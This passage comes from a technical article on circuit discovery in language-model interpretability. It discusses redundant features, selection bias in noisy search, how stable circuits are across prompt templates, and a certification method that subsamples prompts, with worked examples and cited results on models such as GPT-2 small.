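The researcher can check whether the shortlist is missing important features with one extra run that keeps the whole shortlist and ablates everything else. Here the value is 1.6 instead of 2.6, so features missing from the shortlist must matter. This check is less reliable in a language model, because the ablation may also remove parts that work against the right answer, which would hide the loss.

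Scoring from both end states fixes the problem in this example, because the all-off scores put a and b back on the list. It takes only one more forward and backward pass.

However, some features score zero at both ends. Suppose the metric needs feature h and either f or g:

max(0, min(1, f + g) + h − 1)

With all three on, f and g are redundant, so both have slope 0. With all three off, the total is below the threshold, so f and g have slope 0 again. A shortlist made from both end states would include h but leave out f and g, although h has no effect without at least one of them. IG gives f and g a score of 1/6 each and h a score of 2/3, so a low enough cutoff on IG scores would keep all three.

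Another remedy is to remove features over several rounds and recalculate the scores after each one. Once f is gone, any reduction in g lowers the metric, so g no longer looks unimportant. Reducing 20,000 candidates to 200 would take 19,800 rounds if each round removed one feature. It would take only 44 if each round removed a tenth of the remaining features, but a round might then remove f and g together. To guard against this, the researcher can measure v after each round and undo any removal that lowers it sharply.

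These steps remove the lowest-scoring features first, so they may still miss backups that become active only after damage. To find those backups, the researcher has to remove the most important components first, as Gong and colleagues did.

### The best of many noisy trials

Search also tends to overstate the value of the set it chooses. Each measurement of v uses a limited number of prompts, so chance affects the result. The set with the highest measured value probably scored too high by chance.

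Suppose 20,000 features have the same true effect, but their measured effects vary independently from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over 25 prompts, each measurement has a typical error of 0.2. The highest of the 20,000 averages will be about 0.8 above the true effect, while the highest in a shortlist of 200 will be about 0.55 above it.

The bias is smaller if the errors are similar for all candidates, because only differences between their errors can cause the wrong candidate to rank first. If some prompts raise every measurement by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

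Testing the chosen features on fresh prompts gives an unbiased estimate because those prompts played no part in selecting them, but it doesn't correct a poor choice. In greedy search, a feature chosen early by luck can affect every later choice. If the researcher compares several candidates on the fresh prompts and reports the best result, some of the bias returns, and removing it requires a third set of prompts.

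The highest gradient scores have the same problem, because they are also the largest of many noisy averages. But averaging gradients over more prompts takes little computation. With 2,500 prompts, the typical error in the example falls to 0.02. Reaching that error takes 2,500 forward and backward passes with gradient attribution and about 500 million runs with forward selection.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

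Finding a circuit with more prompts of the same kind doesn't necessarily make it apply to other kinds. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient methods produce highly stable circuits across new samples of the data. But *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing earlier work by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuits that EAP-IG finds.

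The circuit found for a task can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits for 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits form two groups, depending on the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

Other rewordings make little difference. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B judged how far one sentence follows from another. Rewording the instruction produced a 200-edge circuit that overlapped with the original by 74.9 per cent. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65 to 70 per cent, and random circuits by less than 5 per cent. The rewording was fairly mild because it kept the labels that mark each part of the prompt.

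A difference between circuits could mean that the model really does the task in different ways. Sun tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2B, using 64 subtasks in which each number had between one and eight digits. For each subtask, Sun ranked the model's edges by importance, then grouped subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This gave about five groups, such as problems where the first number is longer and problems where the second is longer. Swapping only the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, which suggests that at least some of the differences between circuits are real.

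However, the groups depend on the minimum correlation used to form them. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single group, so the model seems to use some of the same parts for all of them, while other parts vary.

Different circuits can also describe the same computation equally well. In the five-feature example, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} both have the highest value possible for a three-feature circuit, but they share only two of the four features that appear in either.

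In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the settings of the gradient method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with a typical one. On one task, five of the settings gave almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but their circuits' overlap with the typical one ranged from 9 to 100 per cent.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can test the circuit from one template on prompts from the other. If it works well on both, the difference in which components the circuits contain may be harmless. If it fails on the second template, it is missing something required for those prompts.

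To get a circuit that applies more widely, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, average the gradients of the model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt, then look for directions that the averaged gradients share. Their method scores attention heads and MLP weights without needing corrupted prompts. On twelve tasks in two small models, they report results comparable to or better than those of edge attribution patching and its variants.

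Averaging a feature's effect over paraphrases works best if the model uses the same features for every paraphrase. Suppose one feature has an effect of 1 on half the paraphrases and 0 on the rest, while another has an effect of 0.6 on all of them. The second has the higher average, 0.6 compared with 0.5, even if the first is essential for half the paraphrases.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

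Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee against limited changes to the prompts. Their method works with any circuit-finding algorithm:

1. Make a random sample by deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Find a circuit using the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge appears.
4. Keep an edge if there is strong statistical evidence that it appears in more than a share τ of such samples.

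The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone replaces r of the prompts. With probability p^r, a random sample leaves out all r of them, so the replacement makes no difference. The replacement can therefore change how often an edge appears by at most 1 − p^r. If the edge originally appears in more than a share τ of the samples, it will still appear in more than half as long as

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

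With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, this allows nine replacements. The same limit covers added and deleted prompts.

Anani and colleagues prove that a kept edge still appears in more than half of the samples after the change. This is weaker than the guarantee they describe, that the circuit stays the same, because the edge could still fall below τ, in which case the method would drop it.

They applied the method to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, using 100 prompts to find each circuit and separate prompts to test it. Both versions reached 100 per cent accuracy on ordinary test prompts, but the certified circuits needed fewer edges. The last two columns show each version's best accuracy on prompts with added distractions.

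| Task | Edges kept, EAP-IG (%) | Edges kept, certified (%) | Accuracy with distractions, EAP-IG (%) | Accuracy with distractions, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30.0 | 12.9 | 99 | 100 |
| IOI-Hard | 20.0 | 12.5 | 85 | 91 |
| Greater-Than | 4.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |

Removing edges that appear inconsistently seems to make circuits smaller without reducing accuracy. But Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of p and τ and reported the best one for each task, so some of the advantage could come from that selection.

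The strongest guarantees come from very small samples. For Greater-Than, the method deleted each prompt with 99 per cent probability, which gives a guarantee that allows 50 changes. With 100 prompts, this leaves an average of one prompt per sample, and more than a third of samples would have none. The result depends on how well the algorithm works with a single prompt and what it does with an empty sample.

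The guarantee doesn't cover a new template that replaces every prompt. It also doesn't show that the circuit is correct, since an algorithm that always returned the same wrong edges would pass easily.

Certification takes little extra time for gradient methods, because the researcher can calculate each prompt's scores once and average them again for every sample. In an image model, certifying with 1,000 samples took only 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit. Greedy search can also reuse its measurements in the first round, but later tests depend on which features it has already chosen. Certifying forward selection with 1,000 samples could therefore take hundreds of times as long as running it once.
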